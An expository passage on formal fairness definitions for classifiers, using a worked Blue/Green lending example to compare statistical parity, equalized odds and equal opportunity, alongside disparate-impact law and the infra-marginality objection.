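# Statistical and individual definitions of fairness in batch classification

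## The classification setting and a worked lending example

Research on algorithmic fairness studies whether automated predictions about people, and the decisions based on them, are fair. Lenders use such predictions to choose among applicants, and courts use them to decide whom to hold before trial. Computer scientists have approached the question largely through formal definitions of fairness, and they have proposed dozens. Each is a mathematical condition that a decision rule either satisfies or violates. Most apply to one kind of task, batch classification, and most compare either groups of people or pairs of people.

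### Batch classification

A classifier is a rule that sorts people into classes, such as approved and refused. In batch classification, a learning algorithm produces the rule once, from past cases with known outcomes, and an organisation then applies it to a whole population.

Each person has features X, which are what the decision-maker knows at the time, such as income, employment and past loans. The protected attribute A, such as race or sex, defines the groups being compared and may or may not be one of the features. The true outcome Y is what the decision-maker wants to know but cannot yet observe, and D is the decision. In the lending example from *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018), Y = 1 if the applicant repays and Y = 0 if they default, while D = 1 if the lender grants the loan and D = 0 if the lender denies it.

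Classifiers usually base decisions on a score S, which estimates how likely a person is to have the outcome. A threshold rule gives one decision to everyone above a cutoff score and the other decision to everyone else. The case for such rules rests on expected costs and benefits. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender g and a default costs it c. Lending to someone whose chance of repaying is s earns sg − (1 − s)c on average, which is above zero exactly when s is greater than c/(g + c). So if the scores are accurate, the best cutoff depends only on g and c, and it is the same for everyone if g and c are. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives the general version, with a separate cost or benefit for each combination of decision and outcome.

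A lender that learns as it goes finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, just as a parole board finds out whether an inmate reoffends only if it releases him. To learn about people it would normally refuse, the lender has to approve some of them. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, call this the need to explore, and they ask when the burden of exploring falls disproportionately on one part of the population. Batch classification leaves this problem out because the past data are fixed and no decision changes what data the learning algorithm receives next.

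Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the textbook chapter *Classification*, point out that the setting also assumes the decision does not influence the outcome. This assumption fails when, for example, a school offers extra help to a student whom a model marks as likely to drop out. Mitchell and colleagues add that the usual performance measures treat each decision separately and give equal weight to all mistakes of the same kind. Yet refusing a loan to one member of a family may damage another member's ability to repay, and losing a loan for college is very different from losing one for a vacation home.

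### Two groups, one lender

Suppose two groups, Blue and Green, each contain 1,000 loan applicants, and each applicant has either a high or a low score. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers would repay a loan, so the scores correspond to repayment probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The groups differ only in that 600 applicants score high in Blue and 200 in Green. The lender approves every high scorer and refuses every low scorer. By the arithmetic above, this is its most profitable policy as long as a default costs more than a quarter of what a repaid loan earns and less than four times that amount.

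Crossing decisions with outcomes gives a two-by-two table for each group, which statisticians call a confusion matrix. Here are the two tables, one on top of the other:

| | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, approved | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Blue, refused | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Green, approved | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Green, refused | 160 | 640 | 800 |

The example stipulates the repayment outcomes in the rows for refused applicants. A real lender could not know these outcomes, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. In practice, the training data may cover only people who received loans, a gap that Mitchell and colleagues discuss as selective labels.

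We can calculate five rates from these counts. P(D = 1 | Y = 1) is the probability of approval among people who would repay, and the other expressions use the same notation.

| Rate | What it divides | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, P(D = 1) | approved ÷ everyone | 60% | 20% |
| Base rate, P(Y = 1) | repayers ÷ everyone | 56% | 32% |
| True positive rate, P(D = 1 \| Y = 1) | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 85.7% | 50% |
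| False positive rate, P(D = 1 \| Y = 0) | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 27.3% | 5.9% |
| Positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 \| D = 1) | approved repayers ÷ all approved | 80% | 80% |

The base rate depends only on the applicants, while the other four also depend on the lender's rule. The false negative rate, which is one minus the true positive rate, is the share of repayers whom the lender turns away. It is 14.3% in Blue and 50% in Green. The lender makes 200 mistakes in each group, so its overall accuracy is 80% in both. In Blue, 120 of the mistakes are loans that are not repaid and 80 are refusals of people who would have repaid. In Green, 40 are unpaid loans and 160 are such refusals.

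It is easy to use the wrong denominator for the false positive rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines it as wrong positive predictions divided by all positive predictions, but that is the false discovery rate, or one minus the positive predictive value. In the lending example, the false discovery rate is 20% for both groups, while their false positive rates differ widely.

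The word "positive" is even more confusing. Here, a positive outcome always means that the applicant repays, and a positive decision means approval. A false positive is therefore a loan to someone who defaults, while a false negative harms an applicant by denying a loan they would have repaid. In criminal risk prediction, a positive outcome is a new offence or arrest, and a positive decision is a high-risk label or detention. A false positive there harms someone who is labelled high-risk or detained but would not have reoffended or been arrested. In the expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues state that they don't use "positive" to imply approval.

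Even within lending, the meaning of "positive" varies, because many models predict default and so count default as the positive. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, propose a condition that equalizes true positive rates, and their example of a positive outcome is "not defaulting on a loan". Corbett-Davies and Goel count the bad outcome as the positive, so they describe the same condition as equal false positive rates. Both descriptions are correct, because a repayer whom the lender refuses is a false negative under the first labelling and a false positive under the second.

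### Classifiers that use chance

So far each applicant gets a definite yes or no. More generally, *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) has a classifier assign each person a probability distribution over outcomes. With two outcomes, this is a single number, d(x), the probability that a person with features x is approved. An ordinary threshold rule is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. A group's approval rate is the average of its members' approval probabilities.

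Randomizing lets a lender reach more combinations of true and false positive rates. With only two score values, thresholds allow just three policies: approve everyone, approve the high scorers, or approve no one. Suppose the lender tosses a fair coin for each Green applicant, following its usual rule on heads and approving on tails. Green's true positive rate is then halfway between 50% and 100%, at 75%, and its false positive rate is halfway between 5.9% and 100%, at about 53%. Barocas and colleagues use such mixtures to fill in the region of achievable rates under a score's curve. The extreme case is a pure lottery, in which every applicant has the same chance of approval whatever the score. If that chance is 40%, the true and false positive rates are both 40% in both groups, and the positive predictive value falls to each group's base rate, 56% for Blue and 32% for Green.

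### Why leaving out the protected attribute is not enough

Many people first think of fairness as denying the classifier access to race or sex. Dwork and colleagues call this idea "fairness through blindness", and Hardt and colleagues call it "fairness through unawareness". Formally, it requires that any two people with the same unprotected features get the same decision. The idea has some support in American constitutional law. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that the law treats government decisions based explicitly on race or gender as presumptively suspect.

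The lender in the example already meets this condition because it uses only the score, and a high scorer gets a loan whether Blue or Green. The approval rates are still 60% and 20%, so blindness does not remove the gap. Whether the gap is unfair is a separate question.

Deleting a column of data does not remove the information in it, because other features, called redundant encodings, often carry the same information. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when they wrote. One such feature barely helps to predict whether a given visitor is female, but a long browsing history contains many of them. If two groups are equal in size and each of a set of independent yes-or-no features points to the right group 55% of the time, a majority vote over 101 features identifies a person's group about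 84% of the time, and a vote over 401 does so about 98% of the time. Real features are rarely independent, so in practice accuracy still grows with more features, but more slowly. If the deleted attribute helps to predict the outcome, a model trained without it can infer it from the other features and end up computing nearly the same function as before.

This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it. Barocas and colleagues imagine a start-up that predicts income from a person's genome. DNA encodes ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in some countries, so the classifier would use ancestry even though no one entered it as a feature, and dropping a few genetic markers would not remove it. It can also be deliberate. Dwork and colleagues class redlining, the practice of denying financial services to neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or people of color, as a well-known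 form of discrimination through redundant encoding.

Removing the proxies too would require defining them, and Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that anyone can say precisely what counts as a proxy. They argue that nearly every commonly used feature correlates at least partly with group membership, including some that many people regard as legitimate, such as education in hiring.

They also object that leaving the attribute out can make the predictions wrong. In many jurisdictions women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that omits gender tends to overstate women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel checked this using data from Broward County, Florida, and scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from one to ten. Among people with a score of seven, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the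 men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who detained everyone at seven or above would jail some women while releasing men with a six, who are more likely to reoffend. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason, and its Supreme Court upheld their use in sentencing in 2016 because they improve accuracy. However, the defendant had objected on due process grounds, and the court did not rule on equal protection.

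Deleting the attribute loses information in the COMPAS case but not in the Pinterest case because the remaining features reveal different amounts about it. When they reveal the attribute almost completely, deletion accomplishes little, since a flexible model with enough data predicts equally well without it, as Mitchell and colleagues note. When they reveal less, deletion changes the predictions and may make them worse for the people it was supposed to protect.

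### Two families of definitions

If hiding the attribute is not enough to ensure fairness, fairness has to be defined in terms of the decisions themselves. Chouldechova and Roth, reporting on a workshop of about fifty experts in Philadelphia in March 2018, sort most of the work on batch classification into two families, statistical and individual definitions. They leave aside emerging work on causal definitions.

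Statistical definitions fix a small number of protected groups and require some rate, such as the approval rate or the false positive rate, to be at least approximately equal across them. Anyone with decisions and outcomes for a representative sample can check such a condition, but its guarantee applies only to the average member of each group.

Individual definitions constrain how a classifier treats particular pairs of people. One might require that two similar applicants have similar chances of approval, and another that a less qualified applicant never have a better chance than a more qualified one. Such guarantees apply to each person, but stating or meeting them seems to require strong assumptions, such as an agreed measure of how similar two people are.

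Corbett-Davies and colleagues divide the definitions differently, separating those that limit the effect of decisions on disparities from those that limit the effect of protected attributes on decisions. This puts blindness and some causal definitions in the same class. Chouldechova and Roth divide definitions by what is compared. In the lending example, someone applying a statistical definition would compare the two groups' approval rates, 60% for Blue and 20% for Green, or their error rates. Someone applying an individual definition would compare two applicants, perhaps a Green low scorer who would have repaid and a Blue high scorer who will default, and ask what could justify giving the first a chance of approval of 0 and the second a chance of 1.

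## Equal approval rates across groups

The simplest statistical definition looks only at how often the lender says yes. Statistical parity holds when the approval rate is the same in every group:

P(D = 1 | A = Blue) = P(D = 1 | A = Green)

The lender in the example violates equal approval rates, approving 60% of one group and 20% of the other. The condition does not depend on the true outcome Y, so an auditor can check it using only a list of decisions and group memberships, without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid.

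### What equal rates guarantee

Under exact parity, learning whether a person was approved gives no information about their group. Half of the 2,000 applicants are Blue, but the lender approves 800 people, of whom 600 are Blue. Someone who learns that an applicant got a loan should therefore raise the probability that the applicant is Blue from 50% to 75%. With equal approval rates, it would stay at 50%. Parity has this effect whatever features the lender uses, which is why Dwork and colleagues credit it with neutralizing redundant encodings, the proxies that make blindness ineffective.

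Real approval rates are almost never exactly equal, so Dwork and colleagues also define parity "up to bias ε". They compare the groups' average probabilities of each outcome, add up the absolute differences, and halve the total, which must be at most ε. With only two outcomes, this is the gap between the approval rates, 0.4 in the example. The same limit does not generally apply to how much a decision reveals about group membership, although they say it does. Here the approved applicants are 75% Blue and 25% Green, a gap of 0.5. The mismatch is worse when approvals are rare. If a lender approved 5% of one group and 1% of another of the same size, the bias would be only 0.04, yet five out of six approved applicants would come from the first group.

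Comparing the rates as a ratio avoids this problem. The four-fifths rule, or 80% rule, requires the lower approval rate to be at least 80% of the higher one. The lender's ratio is 20/60, or about 33%, so it fails. It could pass while still making 800 loans by approving 444 Blue applicants and 356 Green ones. (The inequality that Hardt and colleagues print for this rule, with "at most 0.8", describes a violation.) But the ratio depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. Approval rates of 90% and 72% just pass, although the second group's refusal rate is 28%, almost three times the first group's 10%.

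Conditional statistical parity requires equal rates only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect L:

P(D = 1 | L, A = Blue) = P(D = 1 | L, A = Green)

If L is the score, the lender already satisfies the condition, because it approves every high scorer and refuses every low scorer in both groups. If L is empty, the condition is ordinary parity, and if L contains every unprotected feature, the condition amounts to blindness. The condition's effect therefore depends almost entirely on what L includes, which the formula doesn't specify.

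### The lender at 40%

Suppose the lender adopts ordinary parity and still makes 800 loans, 400 to each group. It approves high scorers first. Blue has more than 400 of them, but Green has only 200, so the other 200 Green loans go to low scorers.

| | Approved | Expected to repay | Expected to default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue high scorers | 400 of 600 | 320 | 80 |
| Green high scorers | 200 of 200 | 160 | 40 |
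| Green low scorers | 200 of 800 | 40 | 160 |

Defaults rise from 160 to 280 because the lender in effect refuses 200 Blue high scorers, of whom 160 would have repaid, and instead approves 200 Green low scorers, of whom 160 are expected to default. The positive predictive value stays at 80% in Blue and drops to 50% in Green. The decision alone no longer reveals anyone's group, but together with the score it sometimes does, because a refused high scorer must be Blue and an approved low scorer must be Green.

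The lender can satisfy parity at any common rate, not just 40%. Starting from 20% in each group, every extra pair of loans goes to one Blue high scorer and one Green low scorer. On average the pair earns the lender g − c, where g is the gain from a repaid loan and c is the cost of a default. If c is larger than g, which is normal in lending, the lender does best by staying at 20%. It then satisfies parity by refusing 400 Blue high scorers whom it used to approve, and no Green applicant is better off.

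### Reasons for wanting it

One reason to accept such drawbacks is that the recorded outcome may not be trustworthy. Error rates and predictive values compare decisions with Y, so if the record of who repaid is skewed against Green, those measures are skewed too. Parity does not use the record. Dwork and colleagues describe a related idea behind affirmative action, that measured qualifications may miss potential people could not develop because they had unequal access to resources. On that view, the strongest members of a disadvantaged group are comparable to the strongest members of the other group, even if their measured qualifications are lower.

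Others care about the distribution itself. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Relative notions of fairness*, loosely connect parity with a broad view of equal opportunity, in which people of similar ability and ambition should be able to achieve similar success in life. They answer the objection that individuals differ in ability and ambition by suggesting that these differences may cancel out across whole groups. A large gap between groups then suggests that opportunities were unequal earlier on.

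Equal approval rates serve this purpose only roughly. As Barocas and colleagues point out, equality in one round of decisions does not always lead to long-run equality, and a resource can be worth less to one group than to another, or even harm it, as with advertisements for payday loans. Parity also places no constraint on who applies. If a bank discouraged a random half of Green from applying and then approved 40% of the applicants from each group, it would lend to 400 Blue people and 200 Green people and still satisfy the definition.

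### Disparate-impact law

American law provides a further reason, although it has never simply required equal rates. A practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but burdens one group more than others. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), traces the doctrine to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court barred an employer from requiring a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements had a disparate impact on Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not make the requirements lawful.

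The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, a plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less adverse impact. If a court applied these steps to the lender, approval rates of 60% and 20% would be enough to start a case. But the lender could point out that its scores are accurate in both groups and that no other policy based on those scores would be as profitable.

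Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed them to remove it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group. That December, the Justice Department cut back its own rules for recipients of federal funds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" that had been in its credit regulation since 1977, effective July 21, 2026 (CFPB, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission followed in August, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

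For employment, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) guidelines are unconstitutional. The office called the commission's approach a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate" that pushes employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, disparate impact should count only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination, and employers should only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The EEOC has since sent a proposal to rescind its guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. However, National Law Review notes that other agencies could keep applying the Uniform Guidelines.

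The law has changed much less than its enforcement. The June opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). As of May, mortgage lenders still faced disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). Both sides have also gone to court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association sued over the CFPB's rule in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). By early September, the Mortgage Bankers Association had challenged a new disparate-impact rule in New Jersey, arguing that it forces lenders to make race-conscious choices (Romero, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's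 new disparate-impact rule*, 2026).

The 40% policy illustrates the mortgage lenders' concern. It approves some Green low scorers and refuses some Blue high scorers, which the lender can do only by looking at each applicant's group. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had unlawfully discriminated by throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. A lender that set its cutoffs by race to equalize approvals would run a similar legal risk.

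### Equal rates, wrong people

Parity constrains what share of each group the lender approves, but not which members. Dwork and colleagues give three examples in which the approval rates are equal but the treatment is still, in their words, "blatantly unfair".

In the first example, called reduced utility, one group's culture steers its most talented students into science and engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the rest of the population does the opposite. An organisation that doesn't know this and looks for talent among finance students may hire from both groups at equal rates but still pick the less talented members of the first group. This mistake comes from ignoring group membership, which parity doesn't require. The organisation could recruit science and engineering students from the first group and finance students from the other, at equal rates, and would be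 better off.

In the self-fulfilling prophecy, a decision-maker deliberately selects unqualified members of a group so that their failure will justify discriminating against the group later. Our lender could do this by giving all 400 Green loans to low scorers. The approval rate would still be 40%, but we would expect 320 of the 400 Green borrowers to default, compared with 80 of the 400 Blue borrowers. The lender could then cite the difference as a reason to stop lending to Green. Hardt and colleagues observe that something similar can happen without malice, when a lender has so little data on one group that it can't tell who is qualified. A defender of parity can add a second requirement, such as choosing the best-qualified applicants within each group. This stops a lender from picking unqualified applicants on purpose, but a lender that can't tell who is qualified would need better data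 to meet the requirement.

The third example, subset targeting, is possible because parity for a group does not imply parity within it. An advertiser can show an ad to equal shares of two groups but choose people in the first group who are likely to be interested and people in the second who are very unlikely to be. The clicks will then come mostly from the first group. In lending, if Green were half men and half women, a lender could approve 80% of Green men and no Green women and still report a rate of 40% for Green. The natural response is to also require parity for subgroups such as Green women, but the number of subgroups grows quickly as more attributes are combined.

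All three examples show that parity is not sufficient for fairness, and Dwork and colleagues claim no more than that. The examples are a serious problem for a regulator who checks only approval rates, but they give little reason to drop parity as one requirement among several.

### The perfect predictor

Hardt and colleagues raise an objection to parity that adding requirements cannot answer. A lender that could foresee exactly who will repay would approve 560 Blue applicants and 320 Green ones. Every loan would be repaid, and no one who would have repaid would be refused. Parity forbids this because the groups' repayment rates differ. At any common approval rate between 32% and 56%, the lender has to make 240 deliberate mistakes by refusing Blue repayers, approving Green defaulters, or both. Outside that range it has to make more. Hardt and colleagues argue that a perfect predictor can hardly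 be discriminatory, since it represents what actually happens. Parity also makes imperfect predictors perform worse, and Hardt and colleagues measure this loss with real credit scores.

The main reply is that a perfect predictor of a biased outcome is not a valid benchmark. This can mean two things. The first is that the record may be wrong. For example, a lender's files might list Green borrowers as defaulting when Blue borrowers in the same position got an extension. Predicting those files perfectly would reproduce the unequal treatment. But parity is the right correction for this problem only if the true repayment rates are equal. Suppose that 44% of Green applicants would really repay, rather than the recorded 32%. A perfect predictor of true repayment would then approve 56% of Blue applicants and 44% of Green applicants, which is not parity and narrowly fails even the four-fifths rule.

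Alternatively, the record may be accurate and the facts it describes unjust. Green applicants may really be less likely to repay because past discrimination left their families with less savings to fall back on. Barocas and colleagues describe the view that decision-makers who ignore such a history compound the injustice by giving people worse decisions because they were already harmed. More accurate prediction would not fix this. But they also note that, taken to its conclusion, the argument would have a bank approve a large loan to someone who cannot repay it. An employer can train a promising recruit who had a poor start, and a university can offer summer classes, but a lender can do less to help an applicant succeed, and a default can hurt the borrower too. For loans, a history of injustice is at least as good a reason for cheaper credit or public subsidies as for equal approval rates.

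## Equal error rates across groups

A lender that foresaw every repayment would violate statistical parity whenever the groups' base rates differ. Hardt and colleagues avoid this by comparing groups only among people with the same true outcome. Their main definition, equalized odds, requires two equalities:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = Blue) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = Green)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = Blue) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = Green)

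The first line equalizes true positive rates and the second equalizes false positive rates. Equal opportunity requires only the first. In lending, this means people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups, but approval rates for people who would default may differ.

A perfect predictor satisfies both definitions, because it approves every repayer and no defaulter in either group. A lender that approves everyone, refuses everyone or chooses applicants by lottery also satisfies both, so meeting them does not show that the decisions are good. The lender in the example meets neither, because both rates are higher in Blue than in Green.

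Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that a 2019 Idaho bill, which never passed, would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups.

### The argument for equal error rates

The first two premises of a common argument for equalized odds are that the recorded outcomes are correct and that a classifier harms people when it misclassifies them. To compare these harms across groups, the argument uses the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people judge an arrangement without knowing their own place in it. Here they know whether they would repay, but not whether they are Blue or Green, and they imagine being a random member of each group with that outcome. The last premise is that the arrangement is fair if, all else being equal, they would not care which group they belonged to.

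Under the lender's usual policy, an applicant who would repay has a 14.3% chance of refusal in the Blue group and a 50% chance in the Green group. Someone who knew only that they would repay would therefore prefer to be Blue. If the rates were equal, they would have no reason to prefer either group.

Misclassification harms repayers more clearly than it harms defaulters. A repayer whom the lender refuses misses out on a loan. A defaulter whom it approves gets the money, but may later face fees and a damaged credit record. Someone who thinks such loans do borrowers little harm has a reason to want equal opportunity, but not equal false positive rates.

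The result also depends on what the veil hides. If it hid whether people would repay as well, their chance of misclassification under the original policy would be 20% in both groups. People who minded both kinds of mistake equally would then be indifferent between the groups, even though the policy violates equalized odds. If they minded only wrongful refusals, they would still prefer Blue, where the chance of being wrongly refused is 8% rather than 16%.

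### Finding a common point

Hardt and colleagues show how to satisfy either definition without retraining the model. Their method, called post-processing, adjusts the existing scores or decisions using each applicant's group. The lender needs past data on scores, groups and outcomes to set up the method, but only the score and group to apply it to a new applicant.

The method is easiest to see on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Under any policy, each group is one point on this graph. Under the usual policy, Blue is at (27.3%, 85.7%) and Green is at (5.9%, 50%). Equalized odds holds when the two points coincide, and equal opportunity holds when they are at the same height.

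A group is at (0%, 0%) if the lender refuses everyone and at (100%, 100%) if it approves everyone. With two scores and randomization, the lender can reach any point in a four-sided region for each group. The corners of the region are those two points, the point for approving only high scorers, and the point for approving only low scorers.

Equalized odds is possible wherever the two regions overlap, and the lender wants a point on the upper-left edge of the overlap, where it approves as many repayers as possible for a given share of defaulters approved. The relevant edge of Blue's region is T = 3.143F and that of Green's is T = 0.469 + 0.531F, where F is the false positive rate and T is the true positive rate. They cross at F = 17.9% and T = 56.4%. There, the lender approves a random 65.8% of Blue's high scorers and none of its low scorers. In Green, it approves all of the high scorers and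 a random 12.8% of the low scorers. Because some approvals are random, applicants in the same group with the same score can receive different decisions.

Equal opportunity leaves more choice, because the lender can pick any common true positive rate. It could lower Blue's rate to 50% or raise Green's to 85.7%. The expected results are:

| Policy | Blue approved | Green approved | Repaid | Defaults |
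|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual cutoff | 600 | 200 | 640 | 160 |
| Equalized odds at the crossing point | 395 | 303 | 496 | 201 |
| Equal opportunity, both at 50% | 350 | 200 | 440 | 110 |
| Equal opportunity, both at 85.7% | 600 | 771 | 754 | 617 |

Equalized odds leaves the lender with fewer repaid loans and more defaults. If a default costs more than about 2.5 times what a repaid loan earns, the crossing point loses money, and the most profitable way to comply is to lend to no one. The usual cutoff stays profitable until a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns.

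Raising Green's true positive rate to Blue's level means approving about 571 low scorers, of whom about 457 default. Green's approval rate would then be 77%, higher than Blue's 60%, even though fewer Green applicants would repay. The lender would rarely choose this. If a default costs more than about 0.62 times what a repaid loan earns, the most profitable way to provide equal opportunity is to refuse 250 Blue high scorers, 200 of whom would have repaid, which doesn't benefit any Green applicant.

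Real credit scores take many values, so each group's achievable rates form an ROC curve. Equal opportunity needs only one cutoff per group, but equalized odds usually requires randomizing between two cutoffs, and the best common rates lie on whichever group's curve is lower at that false positive rate. Hardt and colleagues also prove that if the score is the true probability of repayment given all the features and the group, the best classifier obtained by post-processing the score has an expected cost at least as low as that of any other classifier satisfying the same definition.

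### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tested the definitions on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, belonging to Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people. They counted a person as defaulting if that person fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They assumed a lender that breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting, so it loses about 4.6 times as much on a loan to a defaulter as it earns on a loan to a non-defaulter. They found the most profitable score cutoffs for this lender under five rules.

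| Rule | How it sets cutoffs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Separately for each group, where 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One cutoff for everyone, where 82% do not default overall | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Same approval rate among non-defaulters in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Same approval rates among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
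| Statistical parity | Same overall approval rate in each group | 69.8% |

Under the two most profitable rules, Black non-defaulters were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian non-defaulters. Statistical parity reversed this disadvantage, while equal opportunity removed it at a cost of 7.2% of the maximum profit, less than a quarter of what statistical parity cost. Equalized odds cost more than equal opportunity because it prevented the lender from taking advantage of the scores' greater accuracy for white people.

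These percentages do not estimate what a real lender would lose, because they are based on whether people fall behind on any account, which is much more common than defaulting on a particular new loan. A score that implies an 18% risk of falling behind on any account implies only about a 2% risk of defaulting on a new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader outcome because it shows the difference between their two definitions more clearly.

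The ranking of the rules by cost could also change with other data. Equal opportunity can never cost more than equalized odds, because every policy that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity, but parity can cost less than equalized odds. In the lending example, if a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns, the lender keeps 69% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity, 50% under parity and only 29% under equalized odds.

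### One cutoff, unequal error rates

The main objection to both definitions is that a lender can violate them while holding everyone to the same standard. The lender in the example uses one cutoff, and a high score means an 80% chance of repayment in either group. If h is the share of a group with high scores, then under this policy:

true positive rate = 0.8h / (0.2 + 0.6h)

false positive rate = 0.2h / (0.8 − 0.6h)

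Both rates rise with h, which is 0.6 in Blue and 0.2 in Green. Nothing else in the formulas differs between the groups, so the gaps in error rates come entirely from how risk is distributed.

Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the cutoff at which the lender is just willing to make a loan. A lender that discriminates requires a better chance of repayment from one group than from the other, and the difference appears among applicants at the margin. Error rates also count people far from the margin, who would get the same decision under a slightly different cutoff. Error rates can therefore differ between groups that face the same standard, and a lender can equalize them by applying different standards. Under equalized odds, for example, a high scorer has a 65.8% chance of approval in Blue and a 100% chance in Green.

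*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) measures the problem as the share of people whose decision differs from what a single cutoff on their true probability would give. That share is zero under the usual policy and 15% under equalized odds, which changes the decisions of about 308 of the 2,000 applicants. In experiments on simulated data and two real datasets, on income and medical spending, Biswas and colleagues found that putting more weight on a group constraint tended to raise this share. They tested statistical parity and equal false discovery rates, but not equalized odds.

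Corbett-Davies and colleagues defend a single cutoff with an example from medicine, where the person harmed by a mistake is usually the patient. If early treatment of diabetes is worth 50 times the cost and inconvenience of a blood test, then anyone with a risk above 2% gains from the test on average, and anyone with a lower risk loses. Testing exactly the people above 2% is therefore best for each patient and for every group.

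They then apply a recommended cutoff of 1.5% to risk estimates based on about 15,000 American adults. About 11% of the Asian Americans and 9% of the white Americans had diabetes. The cutoff would select 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of white Americans without diabetes for screening, so the false positive rates are unequal. Equalizing them would mean screening some people at relatively low risk and passing over others at higher risk, without benefiting either group.

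They also prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, in a precise mathematical sense, the policy that maximizes total benefit violates both statistical parity and equal false positive rates. But the theorem is about exact equality. It does not establish how large the gaps will be, and a regulator who tolerated small differences might sometimes accept that policy.

The case is also harder to make in lending than in the medical example, because the screening cutoff depends on the harms and benefits to the patient, while a lender sets its cutoff to maximize profit. Corbett-Davies and colleagues answer in their 2018 version that borrowers, too, bear much of the cost of default, and that any wider effects fall mostly on their own communities. They accept that a bank's best cutoff may not be the best one for society. They also list cases where groups might deserve different cutoffs,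 such as when mistakes harm one group more or when different lending standards would improve the distribution of wealth over time. But they object that equalizing error rates is a poor way to find those cutoffs.

The paper illustrates this with estimates of violent reoffending in Broward County. If 25% is the right cutoff for detention, equalizing false positive rates would require a cutoff of 17% for one group and 31% for the other. The paper assigns the lower cutoff to Black defendants, but its argument requires the reverse. With the cutoffs reversed, white defendants would face detention at too low a risk. Black communities would also be worse off if, as the paper assumes, people released at too high a risk mostly harm members of their own community.

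### Long's argument against equal false positive rates

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves, even when the groups have no connection to race or disadvantage. Long treats the bad outcome as the positive one, as in criminal risk tools. In lending, a false positive is then someone who would repay but is refused a loan, so the argument is against requiring equal opportunity.

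Suppose a teacher grades two sections of 30 students. In Section 1, 20 students deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1 and 20 in Section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. So in Section 1, 2 of the 20 students who deserve an A (10%) get a B, compared with 4 of 10 (40%) in Section 2. Filbert, one of those four, complains that being in Section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade.

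Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake, but not about his section. The teacher would have graded his paper the same way in Section 1, and a B there is just as likely to be wrong. This leads to a general argument:

1. A higher false positive rate gives a group's members no reason to wish they belonged to the other group.
2. If an inequality gives them no such reason, they have no complaint of unfair procedure based on it.
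3. If no member has such a complaint, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

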